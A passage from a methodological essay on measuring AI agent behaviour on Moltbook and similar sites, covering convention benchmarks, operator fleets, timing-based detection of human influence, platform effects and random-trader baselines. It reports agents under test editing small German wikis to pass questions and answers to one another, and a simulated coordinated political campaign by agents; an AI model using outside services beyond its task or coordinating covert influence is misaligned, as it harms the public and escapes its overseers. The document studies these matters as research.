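In the naming game, ten of the twelve models formed conventions, as human groups do. Five of them agreed in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list. These five models still converged on the same name as one another, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of the test's minimum of 50. The fixed order had helped the agents agree, and a shared preference for a particular letter explained much of the remaining agreement. The human result did not reveal either influence, because it established only that a convention should form.

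Bin Tareaf also reports that none of the seven models with a measurable tipping point fell within the human range of 21–25%. Two tipped at 20% and five at 30% or more. But in a group of 24, one agent is about 4% of the group, which is about the width of the human range, so the two models that tipped at 20% may not differ from people.

Small changes in presentation had large effects on some models. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A difference between agents and humans found with one version of a prompt could therefore disappear with another. The benchmark also covers only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so it is a poor guide to the strongest current models.

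### Putting both populations on one platform

A stronger study would run people and agents at the same time on a site new to both. Researchers can randomly assign each person and each agent to take part alone or with live peers, although they can't randomly assign whether a participant is a person or an agent. This design would give all four quantities in the equation above. The human solo condition works like the independent condition in Salganik and colleagues' music market. Guilbeault and colleagues also ran a version of their game for solitary players, in addition to pairs and groups of up to 50.

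Both populations need the same starting feed, but a feed of AI posts may be familiar to agents and strange to people. One solution is to start half the groups in each population with posts by people and the other half with posts by agents. If agents and people respond alike to the same posts, any difference between their live groups probably comes from what they write rather than how they react to it.

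The task has to be one that both humans and agents can do, such as choosing a rule for the site or naming an unfamiliar object. Its content also affects how people behave. *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* reports that people kept trying new answers for longer when their labels had to fit a story than when they were naming a face. A difference between agents that write hashtags and people who name faces could therefore come from the material as well as from the population.

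The human and AI groups also have to see the same kind of information. In Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs of people played a colour-matching game, and pairs with more information took longer to form a convention. If an agent's prompt lists its last five results, each person should see their own last five on screen. Both groups should also get the same description of who else is on the site, because telling only the agents that their readers are AIs would add the effect of audience framing to the comparison.

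Researchers can give every participant the same number of turns, at the same times, and the same maximum post length, so that a few tireless agents don't fill the site. People will still get bored and leave, so whenever someone drops out of a human group, researchers can remove an agent from a matching agent group at the same point. The groups also need to be the same size, since Flint and colleagues found that larger groups settle on the same word more consistently.

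Two mismatches between human and agent groups are harder to remove. First, people can earn real money, while an agent's points are only text in its prompt. Varying the payment would at least show how much people's results depend on it. Second, fifty people differ from one another far more than fifty copies of a model do. Researchers could add agent groups that mix models and personas, and report their results separately from those of the groups of copies.

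Suppose there are $g$ groups in each of the four conditions, and results vary between groups with a standard deviation of $s$. The standard error of the difference between the two interaction effects is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{g}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{g}}.$$

With 15 groups per condition and $s = 10$ points, this is about 5.2 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The study would probably detect the 15-point difference in case 2 of the slogan example, but not a difference of 5 points. With 24 members per group, the study would need 720 people, half of them working alone.

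### People who write with AI

A human group is a poor baseline if its members paste in answers from a chatbot. In the simplest case, where participants work alone and a share $q$ of their answers comes from the same model as the agents, the measured gap between humans and agents shrinks to $1-q$ times its true size. If 30% of the answers come from the model, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 14. The error could be larger in live groups, because other people read the AI-written posts and respond to them.

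Goyal and colleagues checked their Reddit data with the program they had trained to tell Reddit from Moltbook. It rated about 1% of Reddit texts as at least 90% likely to be from Moltbook, and removing them barely changed the results. This suggests that few of the Reddit texts sound like Moltbook's agents, but it is less informative about text that people wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish. General-purpose AI detectors are not accurate enough to replace this check. Zhu and colleagues tried seven on posts from Chirper and from people on Mastodon, and the best scored 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

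Preventing participants from using AI is more dependable. Researchers can run the study in a laboratory on computers without access to other sites, or they can block pasting and record how each text was typed. After the study, they can also ask participants whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay, and repeat the analysis without those who say they did.

Older human data avoid the problem of participants using AI. Reddit users had no chatbots in 2008, and Guilbeault and colleagues finished collecting their data in February 2020. But older data are more likely to have leaked into the models' training data. New human groups avoid that risk, but researchers need to prevent participants from using AI.

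### How much human groups differ

Human results vary between communities, so no single figure can serve as the baseline for agents. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 across the Reddit communities and from 0.77 to 0.82 across Moltbook's. Even the most unequal human community was more equal than every agent community, which is better evidence of a difference than the two overall figures. Still, five communities on one site are a small sample of how people behave online.

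Bin Tareaf's human figures are mostly averages over many experiments, but the tipping range comes from a single experiment. The participants were mainly from wealthy Western countries, and offers in bargaining games vary considerably between cultures. An agent group that falls outside the published range may still behave like some human groups.

Ranking an agent group among many human groups is safer. Suppose researchers run 15 human groups and one agent group, and the agents behave just as people do. The agent group will still rank highest or lowest of the sixteen 12.5% of the time (2 in 16). Reducing that to 5% requires 39 human groups. Running the agent group several times also helps, since one run may be unusual, just as one human group may be.

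## One operator, many accounts

Fifty accounts on Moltbook may all belong to one person, in which case their agreement may be that person's opinion posted fifty times rather than fifty people making up their own minds. To find out how much of an apparent society one person can produce, researchers can compare many accounts run by one operator with agents that different people set up.

### Four kinds of human influence

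People can influence what an account posts in four ways. The most direct is *posting by hand*, where a person sends text to Moltbook's server with the account's access key and the site shows it as an agent's post. A person can also *prompt an agent to post*. They may dictate the text, such as a manifesto, or decide only when the agent posts. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of how agents describe themselves, quotes a post by an account called S1nth whose owner had simply told it to post.

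Standing instructions affect every post without further action by the person who wrote them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that an agent's creator in practice determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, though some creators leave it more freedom than others. One person can also run many accounts and use any of the other methods on all of them.

Researchers have to treat these four differently. They should drop posts written by hand, because no agent wrote them, and record prompts as outside events. They should hold standing instructions constant when they compare agents with and without live peers. Shared ownership doesn't disqualify any post, but it reduces the number of independent cases. But the four look alike in an archive. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which draws on two months of Moltbook data, concludes that nobody can tell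 from the site whether a given agent acts alone, follows a person's directions or is a person.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

The best-known evidence on ownership is in *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz. At the end of January 2026, Wiz's researchers found a key in the site's public code that opened the whole database to anyone. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple loop could create millions. It also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The researchers could also rewrite other accounts' posts, and did so once as a test. Anyone else could have done the same until Moltbook closed that gap on 1 February.

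Wiz described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of 88 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it divides all registrations by all owners. Those registrations include accounts that never wrote anything and many agents that may never have had an owner. Even in October, fewer than one in ten registered agents had a verified owner. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026), who was not involved in the study by Li, Li and Zhou, counted 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented by 10 February and identified 18,651 owners. If those records are complete, each owner had about three active accounts on average.

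An "owner" in both counts is a login, usually tied to an account on X, and one person can have several. Li found that 31% of the owners' X accounts had no followers, which may mean people created them just for Moltbook. There could therefore be far fewer people than owners.

### Human influence from timing

Li tried to measure how many accounts people were prompting. Most agents on Moltbook visit on a schedule, which Li took to be every four hours or longer. Li reasoned that an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless a person is telling it when to post, which would make the timing irregular.

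The measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. It is 0 if every gap is four hours, and 2 if the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of eight. Li used only posts, because agents may comment in reaction to others, and ignored gaps shorter than one second. Li required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 accounts, 18% of the total.

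| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 16.9% |

Li classed the 15.3% of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced.

### What an undisturbed agent would score

It is possible to work out what an agent should score if nobody interferes. Suppose it wakes every $T$ hours and posts with probability $p$ on each visit, regardless of what it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next then has mean $1/p$ and variance $(1-p)/p^2$. Each visit takes up $T$ hours, so the coefficient of variation is

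$$\frac{T\sqrt{1-p}\,/\,p}{T/p} = \sqrt{1-p}.$$

The agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than 75% of its visits. An agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth scores 0.95. Li would label both "mixed", although their schedules are perfectly regular and nobody prompted them.

$T$ cancels out of the formula, but it still affects the score, because an agent that visits more often needs a lower $p$ to write the same number of posts. An agent that averages five posts a day scores 0.41 if it visits every four hours and 0.95 if it visits every half hour, as in the version of the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote. Li's figures suggest that many of the "autonomous" accounts were not on a four-hour schedule. Their median output was 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit can write only six.

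In this simple model the coefficient never exceeds 1, so Li might still be right about the accounts above 1. But real agents depart from the model in ways that have nothing to do with prompting. *Autoreflection* lists several: a mention can wake an agent early, the site can make it wait and retry, its owner can shut the laptop, or the owner's credit with the model's provider can run out. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the gaps between all actions, including comments, for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. They classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients of at least 0.7. One of these had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These figures show that software can be very irregular when it works in bursts, though they are not directly comparable with Li's, which exclude comments.

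Li's method can also make the opposite error. A person who posts at random moments will score about 1 in the long run, but an account with five posts has only four gaps. Four random gaps give a coefficient below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas one uses. Among accounts with exactly five posts, random posting alone could therefore produce about the same share of "autonomous" accounts as the 15.3% Li found overall. Requiring twenty posts would nearly eliminate this error but would exclude even more accounts.

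Regular timing is good evidence that software sent the posts, but weak evidence of who decided what was in them. A script on a timer will look autonomous by Li's measure even if a person wrote every word. Li grouped posts by meaning, and in one group of 156 posts about "minting" a cryptocurrency token called CLAW, 64% counted as autonomous. Zhang and colleagues found a single CLAW command posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and concluded that it was a coordinated operation.

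### Signals that should have agreed

Li compared the timing labels with two other signs of human involvement. One was the content of the posts, such as promotional language or phrases that suggest a completed assignment. The other was the owner's X account, including its number of followers and whether its name looked machine-made. Li expected both to correlate with timing, but the strength of association was only 0.04 in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1. Associations this weak could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20 and 0.42).

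Li interprets this as a sign that the three measures capture separate aspects of human influence. That may be true, since one owner can write a promotional standing instruction that an agent follows on schedule, while another can prompt an agent at odd hours but leave the subject open, as S1nth's owner did. But the same result would appear if timing did not measure human influence at all, or if the content markers were too crude. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, so it neither supports nor refutes the timing labels. Li acknowledges this and notes that there are no posts of known origin to check the labels against.

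### The shutdown

Li therefore relies on a natural experiment, an outside event that affected some accounts more than others. Li reports that the security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and that owners then had to set up new access keys for all agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (It is unclear why the overall figure differs from the 54.8% of accounts above 1.0.) Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first and that this validates the labels.

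The order in which accounts returned might show which owners were paying attention, but it can't show who wrote the posts, because an attentive owner can reconnect a fully automatic agent and then leave it alone. Li's paper also describes the opposite order. It reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% on 3–6 February, and says this happened because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people did. If either order counts as support, the order of return is a weak test.

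The shutdown may also have produced the irregular timing. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. If one of its 21 gaps is instead a 44-hour shutdown, the coefficient rises to about 1.4, and Li would class the agent as human-influenced. Li does not describe removing such gaps. Accounts that posted shortly before the shutdown and returned within six hours of the restart all have such a gap, while accounts that joined later or never came back do not. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than the rest even if nobody had prompted any of them.

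It is also doubtful that the site was offline for the whole period. Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is 68 hours, or 44 if the site restarted on 2 February. But Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer four hours after the supposed start, and its researchers could still change posts after midnight. *Autoreflection* quotes posts from 1 and 2 February, Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 2 February, and *MoltNet* (2026) lists several datasets that cover all three days. Li's own data include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. There may have been a shorter interruption or a reset of keys, but the data do not show a clean break that could serve as an experiment.

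A better test would use agents whose prompting history is known. Researchers could run some agents that nobody prompts and others whose owners log every prompt, then check how often the timing method classifies them correctly.

### The origins of six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment, then looked up the timing label of the account that wrote it. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

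| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
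| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li emphasises that none of the themes came from a clearly autonomous account. This is no evidence that people started the themes, because only four of the accounts the themes came from had a timing label, and only 15.3% of all labelled accounts were autonomous. Four labelled accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time ($0.847^4 = 0.51$).

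The timing labels did not affect the verdicts either. Under Li's rule, a theme counted as probably human if its first account had a coefficient above 1 *or* if the theme became less than half as common after the restart. All four "probably human" themes meet the second condition, so their verdicts would have been the same whatever the timing labels.

The verdicts therefore depend on the declines, which have other explanations. Talk of consciousness and "my human" would probably have declined even without a shutdown, once the new agents had introduced themselves. Li's explanation also conflicts with the claim that human-operated accounts returned first, because themes that depended on people should then have recovered quickly.

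For consciousness, Li adds that the first post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and takes this sophistication as a sign that a human composed it carefully. But language models write such text easily. The post is probably by an account called Dominus, since *Autoreflection* cites an early Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". On the site's first night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software clearly ran the account, although its owner could still have asked for any particular post.

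Even when a person started a theme, other agents may have spread it. *Autoreflection* traces the word *isnad*, the Islamic term for the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet. The word reached Moltbook through AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim family in Singapore, whose set-up included Sufi traditions and prayer reminders. Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted the idea as a way to check where software came from. The word then appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts, of which 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0 and only 34 mentioned AI-Noon. The operator's instructions explain where the word came from, and interaction between agents plausibly explains how it spread. Measuring that spread would require comparing these agents with similar ones that never saw the posts.

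### Signs of a shared operator

Li has better evidence that some accounts worked together. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li collected by 5 February. Nearly all their comments with a usable date were from that day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They commented on average about 12 minutes after a post appeared, and independent programs with similar delays would usually have commented minutes apart, so the short gaps strongly suggest a common schedule.

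Whether one person ran all four accounts is less certain. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, and Li acknowledges that there may have been several operators. The 32.4% share is also uncertain. Li describes the collection up to 5 February as exhaustive, but it contains about 406,000 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million on the busiest day between 4 and 6 February.

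Zhang and colleagues looked for shared operators across the whole site with four signals.

| Signal | What they found | How it could arise without a shared operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text under different names | 4,300 texts, posted 20,211 times | Agents copy a popular template |
| Activity in the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs of accounts | Agents wake on the same schedule |
| Names that differ only in a number | 301 groups | Different people choose an obvious name |
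| Replies to one's own posts | 1,183 accounts | An agent adds to its own post |

The most closely matched pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, overlapped in 61 of 64 periods. One operator would explain this well, but so would two agents that wake at the same minute of every hour. Names are no easier to interpret. Li's search, which also removed endings such as "bot" and "ai", put 31% of early accounts into groups with a shared name. One group had 125 accounts named some version of "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently. The case for a shared operator is stronger when an account shows several of these signals.

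Researchers also need to look at short periods. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset built to detect coordinated agents, reports that 98% of the episodes it detected lasted less than a day, so monthly averages could hide them.

### How much a fleet counts as evidence

When accounts share an owner, a large sample can contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose there are $n$ accounts, each owner has $m$ of them, and two accounts with the same owner have a correlation of $\rho$ in some outcome. The earlier formula for the effective number of independent observations then needs $m$ in place of $n$ in the denominator, because only accounts with the same owner are correlated:

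$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Take Wiz's figures of 1.5 million accounts and 88 per owner. The correlation is unknown, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Correlation between accounts of one owner | Effective number of accounts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 155,000 |
| 0.5 | about 34,000 |

If each owner's accounts always did the same thing, the correlation would be 1 and the effective number would equal the number of owners, 17,000. All these figures are upper limits, because agents of different owners also read each other's posts.

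The effective number falls much further when some owners have many more accounts than others. The formula then uses $\sum m_i^2/n$ in place of $m$, where owner $i$ has $m_i$ accounts. If one owner has 500,000 of the 1.5 million accounts and the other owners share the rest equally, the effective number falls to about 90, even with a correlation of only 0.1. A third of the simple average then depends on one person's choices, and adding more small owners does little to change that.

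Researchers can avoid this by averaging each owner's accounts and treating owners as the observations. The result then describes the typical owner rather than the typical account, but a single fleet can no longer determine it. Where ownership is unknown, they can group accounts by the signals above and repeat the analysis with stricter and looser groupings. The loss of effective sample size may be modest for accounts that actually write. With Li's average of three accounts per owner and a correlation of 0.5 between accounts with the same owner, 55,932 accounts provide about as much information as 28,000 independent ones, if no fleet is very large.

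### Building the single-operator baseline

In an experiment, researchers know who runs each account and can add one element at a time. Suppose each group has fifty accounts on its own copy of a small site.

| Condition | Who sets up the accounts | What the accounts can read |
|---|---|---|
| Script | One operator | Nothing |
| Shared instructions | One operator | Their own posts |
| Shared instructions, live | One operator | Everyone's posts |
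| Separate instructions | Fifty operators | Their own posts |
| Separate instructions, live | Fifty operators | Everyone's posts |

The script posts prepared messages on a timer and ignores everything else on the site. It shows which measurements a person could produce without any agents. For example, ten accounts that each post a sentence about governance 10,000 times would match the 99,952 mentions of governance that Zhang and colleagues counted on Moltbook. A script can also give fifty accounts the same creed and have them answer one another in a fixed order. If the script scores as high as the live site on some measure, a high score on that measure is not evidence of a society.

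With shared instructions, a model writes the posts but sees nothing from other accounts. The difference from the script reflects how the model interprets the operator's wishes. Letting the same agents read one another's posts then shows the effect of interaction within a fleet. Comparing the two conditions in which agents read only their own posts shows the effect of having a common operator. Comparing only live groups would mix this effect with any difference between the interaction effects, and comparing live agents with live people has the same problem.

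Real sites contain both fleets and independent agents, so another useful experiment is to place a fleet among independent agents and measure only the independent ones. Comparing them with similar agents on a site without the fleet shows how much one operator can change what other people's agents do. Including the fleet's own posts would make the operator seem to have persuaded accounts it already controlled.

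Each fleet counts as one observation of an operator, however many accounts it has. If the same researcher writes the instructions for all the fleets, the results may reflect that researcher's style, so different people should write them. The models, schedules and number of posts have to match across conditions.

Operators who work separately may still give their agents nearly the same instructions. OpenClaw supplies a default persona file, which in one version begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If forty of the fifty operators keep it, their agents share most of their instructions even though no one person controls them all, so similar posts about selfhood would not be surprising. Researchers should save every persona file and add a condition in which every operator must write their own.

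The operators should also log each time they prompt an agent or post by hand. Allowing only some operators to step in would measure how much difference prompting makes. The logs would also supply the known cases that Li lacked.

The main weakness of this baseline is that volunteers in an experiment have little reason to behave like someone promoting a cryptocurrency. Paying them according to how widely their slogan spreads would make their behaviour more realistic, although real promoters can also buy more accounts and change tactics when the site blocks them.

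### Thirteen agents on one server

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, carried out part of this design on Moltbook itself. They ran thirteen agents from one server for a week. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in all, and all followed the same heartbeat file. On each visit they checked for replies, read the 25 newest posts, commented on three, and wrote a post if they had something to say. One agent kept the default settings, four had different personalities, four ran on different models, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory.

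| What varied | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9 words (Oracle) | 261 words (Explainer) |
| Model | 96 words (GPT 5.4) | 216 words (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Autonomy and memory | 66 words (Drifter) | 93 words (Ghost) |

The default agent averaged 92 words. Personality also affected tone. An agent called Contrarian used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the default agent (32.7 per hundred sentences, compared with 10.8).

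The four personality agents had the same operator, model, server and schedule, yet one wrote 28 times as much per post or comment as another. Looking for similar writing is therefore not a reliable way to find accounts that share an operator, because an operator can make its accounts write like different people. The varied comments of Li's four accounts are consistent with this.

Wilson and colleagues had only one agent per condition, so they couldn't measure how much two identical agents would have differed. This matters little for the gap between 9 and 261 words, particularly as Oracle was instructed to speak rarely, but it matters more for their finding that Ghost, which had no memory, posted in eleven communities while Sentinel, which had memory, posted in four. They suggest that an agent without memory doesn't become attached to a community, but a second Ghost might have posted in only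 five. Running one agent for four hundred sessions doesn't solve this, because each session can influence the next.

Another flaw in the comparison between models is that the agents did not all receive the same prompt. The default agent's timer prompt was to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the prompt for agents on the four other models was only to engage with the platform. This could explain some of the differences between the default agent and the others, but not the differences among the other four models, which shared a prompt.

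All thirteen agents read live posts, so the experiment measures the effect of their settings, not of interaction. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand when the server or the site's limits interrupted them, so even these agents did not keep a perfectly regular schedule.

### A simulated influence campaign

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated accounts that work for one campaign. They put fifty agents on a site modelled on X for fifty rounds and repeated this ten times. Some agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the rest played ordinary users with profiles taken from real accounts. In one condition, the campaign agents had only the shared goal. In a second, they also received a list of their teammates, and in a third, they had the list and discussed strategy every five rounds.

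| | Shared goal | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Similarity among campaign agents' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Similarity among ordinary agents' posts | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

When the campaign agents shared only a goal, their posts were already much more alike than the ordinary agents' posts. Naming their teammates raised the similarity by only 0.01. Orlando and colleagues report this rise as statistically significant, but their test treats pairs of posts as independent observations, although the posts came from only ten runs. Relative to the variation between runs, re-sharing rose much more than similarity did.

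They conclude that simply revealing which agents share a goal can produce almost as much coordination as joint planning. However, the prompt that named the teammates also told agents that they "must actively coordinate" and that "coordination is not optional". The increase in re-sharing may therefore come from the instruction, the names, or both. Separating the two effects would require one prompt with only the names and another with only the instruction.

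All the campaign agents could also read the feed, so the simulation can't show how much of their similarity came from the shared goal and how much from copying one another. Separating the two would require running campaign agents with the same instructions that see only their own posts. If their posts also had a similarity of about 0.86, the instructions alone could explain the similarity.

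## Keeping the agents and changing the platform

Moltbook's software delivers everything an agent reads on the site and limits when and where it can post. Agents with different models and operators may therefore behave alike because they use the same site. Researchers can test this by running the same agents on a different version of the site, or by filling the same site with accounts that have no preferences.

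### Rules, defaults and instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4% of Moltbook's posts up to 9 March were in one community, called general. They also collected 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, in which every posting example used general as the destination. New agents also join general and four other communities by default, according to De Marzo, Marin and Garcia. An agent that copies the example will post in general whatever its interests are, so the concentration of posts there is poor evidence that agents attracted one another.

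Zerhoudi and colleagues also used the archived files to compare behaviour before and after six changes to the site, mostly with a week of data on each side. Four of the comparisons appear to show dramatic differences in behaviour.

| Change | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every 30 minutes, not every few hours (5 February) | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| Limits on an agent's first day (8 February) | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
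| Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in general (14 February) | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| New checklist for visits, with advice not to post "just because it's been a while" (about 1 March) | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

But Moltbook was changing so fast that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a rule. Cryptocurrency posts in general fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This means the community's posts on other subjects fell by about 79%, so most of the decline probably had nothing to do with the instruction.

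The effect of the first-day limits of 3 posts and 20 comments is similarly uncertain. New agents' posts hardly changed, while their other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 could cause that drop only if a few newcomers had previously written nearly all the comments. Comments also collapsed across the whole site on 11 and 12 February, within a week after the change.

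Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work, and that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. The March checklist gives the second claim little support. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads whose author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only four days after the change, so a slower effect remains possible.

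They also attribute to the model whatever persisted through all six changes, such as the agents' flattering tone. But the posting example that used "general" also persisted through those changes, so a behaviour can survive either because it comes from the model or because nobody changed the part of the site that produces it.

### From ranking to attention and back

Ranking can turn a small accident into a large inequality. Suppose two equally good posts appear at the same time on a site that lists the most upvoted posts first. In this invented example, 60% of visiting agents read the top post, 20% read the second, and one reader in ten upvotes. The post that happens to receive the first vote moves to the top, where it gets three times as many readers and therefore three times as many votes, which keep it there. After 1,000 visits it has about 60 votes and the other has about 20. If the site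 shuffled the order for each visitor, both would have about 40.

Visible vote counts can widen the gap further. If a high count raised the share of readers who upvote the leading post from 10% to 12%, that post would end with about 72 votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on a human site in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook's first twelve days, found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. It suggests that public vote counts and trending feeds created this kind of popularity loop, but that models may also have learned from human text to defer to popular accounts. The loop probably mattered less for comments. Li found that when an agent first commented on another agent's post, the post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases and 100 to 999 upvotes in only 0.5%.

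Position in the feed also had the largest effect in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. The researchers tried adding verified news, moving it up the feed, and attaching celebrity names to it, and all three made agents engage with news more. The effect of position doesn't show that agents prefer news, because an account that simply reads from the top would respond the same way.

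A feed can create a feedback loop without counting votes. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions. In May and June 2026, these agents found they could edit some small German wikis and used them to leave one another questions and answers. The wiki had no index, only a list of the latest edits. Editing a page moved it back to the top of that list, where the next agent was more likely to find it and edit it again.

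De Marzo and colleagues simulated this with agents that had no information about what any page contained. Each agent created a new page 26% of the time, the observed rate, and otherwise picked a line at random from the last 100 edits.

| Agents that wrote on the page | Share of pages, simulated | Share of pages, observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
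| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

So picking recent lines at random is enough to produce a few crowded pages and many quiet ones, but the agents may not have done that. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time. If a fifth of the active agents had a question about OECD statistics, they could fill a fifth of the recent edits, and a fifth of newcomers would look for the OECD page. The data would then look much like random copying from the feed, even if every agent chose its page for its content.

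The same study found that new agents' usernames resembled recent ones. When 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it in theirs. The site's rules alone can't explain this, because nothing on the wiki required newcomers to reuse earlier names. Either the agents copied earlier names, or their similar tasks suggested similar names.

### Random traders

Economists faced much the same problem with markets. In a double auction, buyers and sellers can name prices at any time, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's offer. People in laboratory double auctions quickly come close to the best possible result, and economists usually attributed this to the traders' efforts to make money. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that named prices at random.

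*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes the set-up, which had six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell, and each buyer a private value for every unit it could buy. When its turn came, a selling program picked any price between its cost and $200 with equal probability, and a buying program picked any price between zero and its value. The programs did not remember, learn or try to increase their profits, and were restricted only from trading at a loss.

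The outcome measured was allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains divided by the largest gains possible. It was about 99% for the random programs and virtually the same for students trading under the same conditions. It was much lower for random programs that could trade at a loss.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example that helps explain why. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is $(10+8+6)-(1+3+5)=15$, when the three highest values are matched with the three lowest costs. If all five units change hands, the total gain is $30-25=5$ however the traders pair up, and efficiency is 33%. An efficient market therefore has to prevent some trades. The auction helps because only the highest bid and the lowest offer count at any moment, and buyers who bid at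 random tend to bid more when their values are high. Once the best-placed traders have finished, the rule against losses stops most of the others from trading.

Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that avoiding losses is something traders do, not a rule of the market. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because nobody else knows that value. When traders were allowed to make losses, efficiency collapsed. Sunder regards the restriction as so weak that it hardly differs from a budget limit. Both sides accept the surprising result that traders who merely avoid losses can reach high efficiency.

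Gjerstad and Shachat also show that random traders match people on efficiency but not on prices. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for a program with a simple form of learning.

A third objection concerns a rule that Gode and Sunder mentioned only as a simplification: every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91.0% with it and 49.7% without it, partly because traders whose bids or offers were cancelled got another chance to name a price. This supports the idea that rules matter, but not all double auctions have the rule that made the difference here.

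### Accounts that post and vote at random

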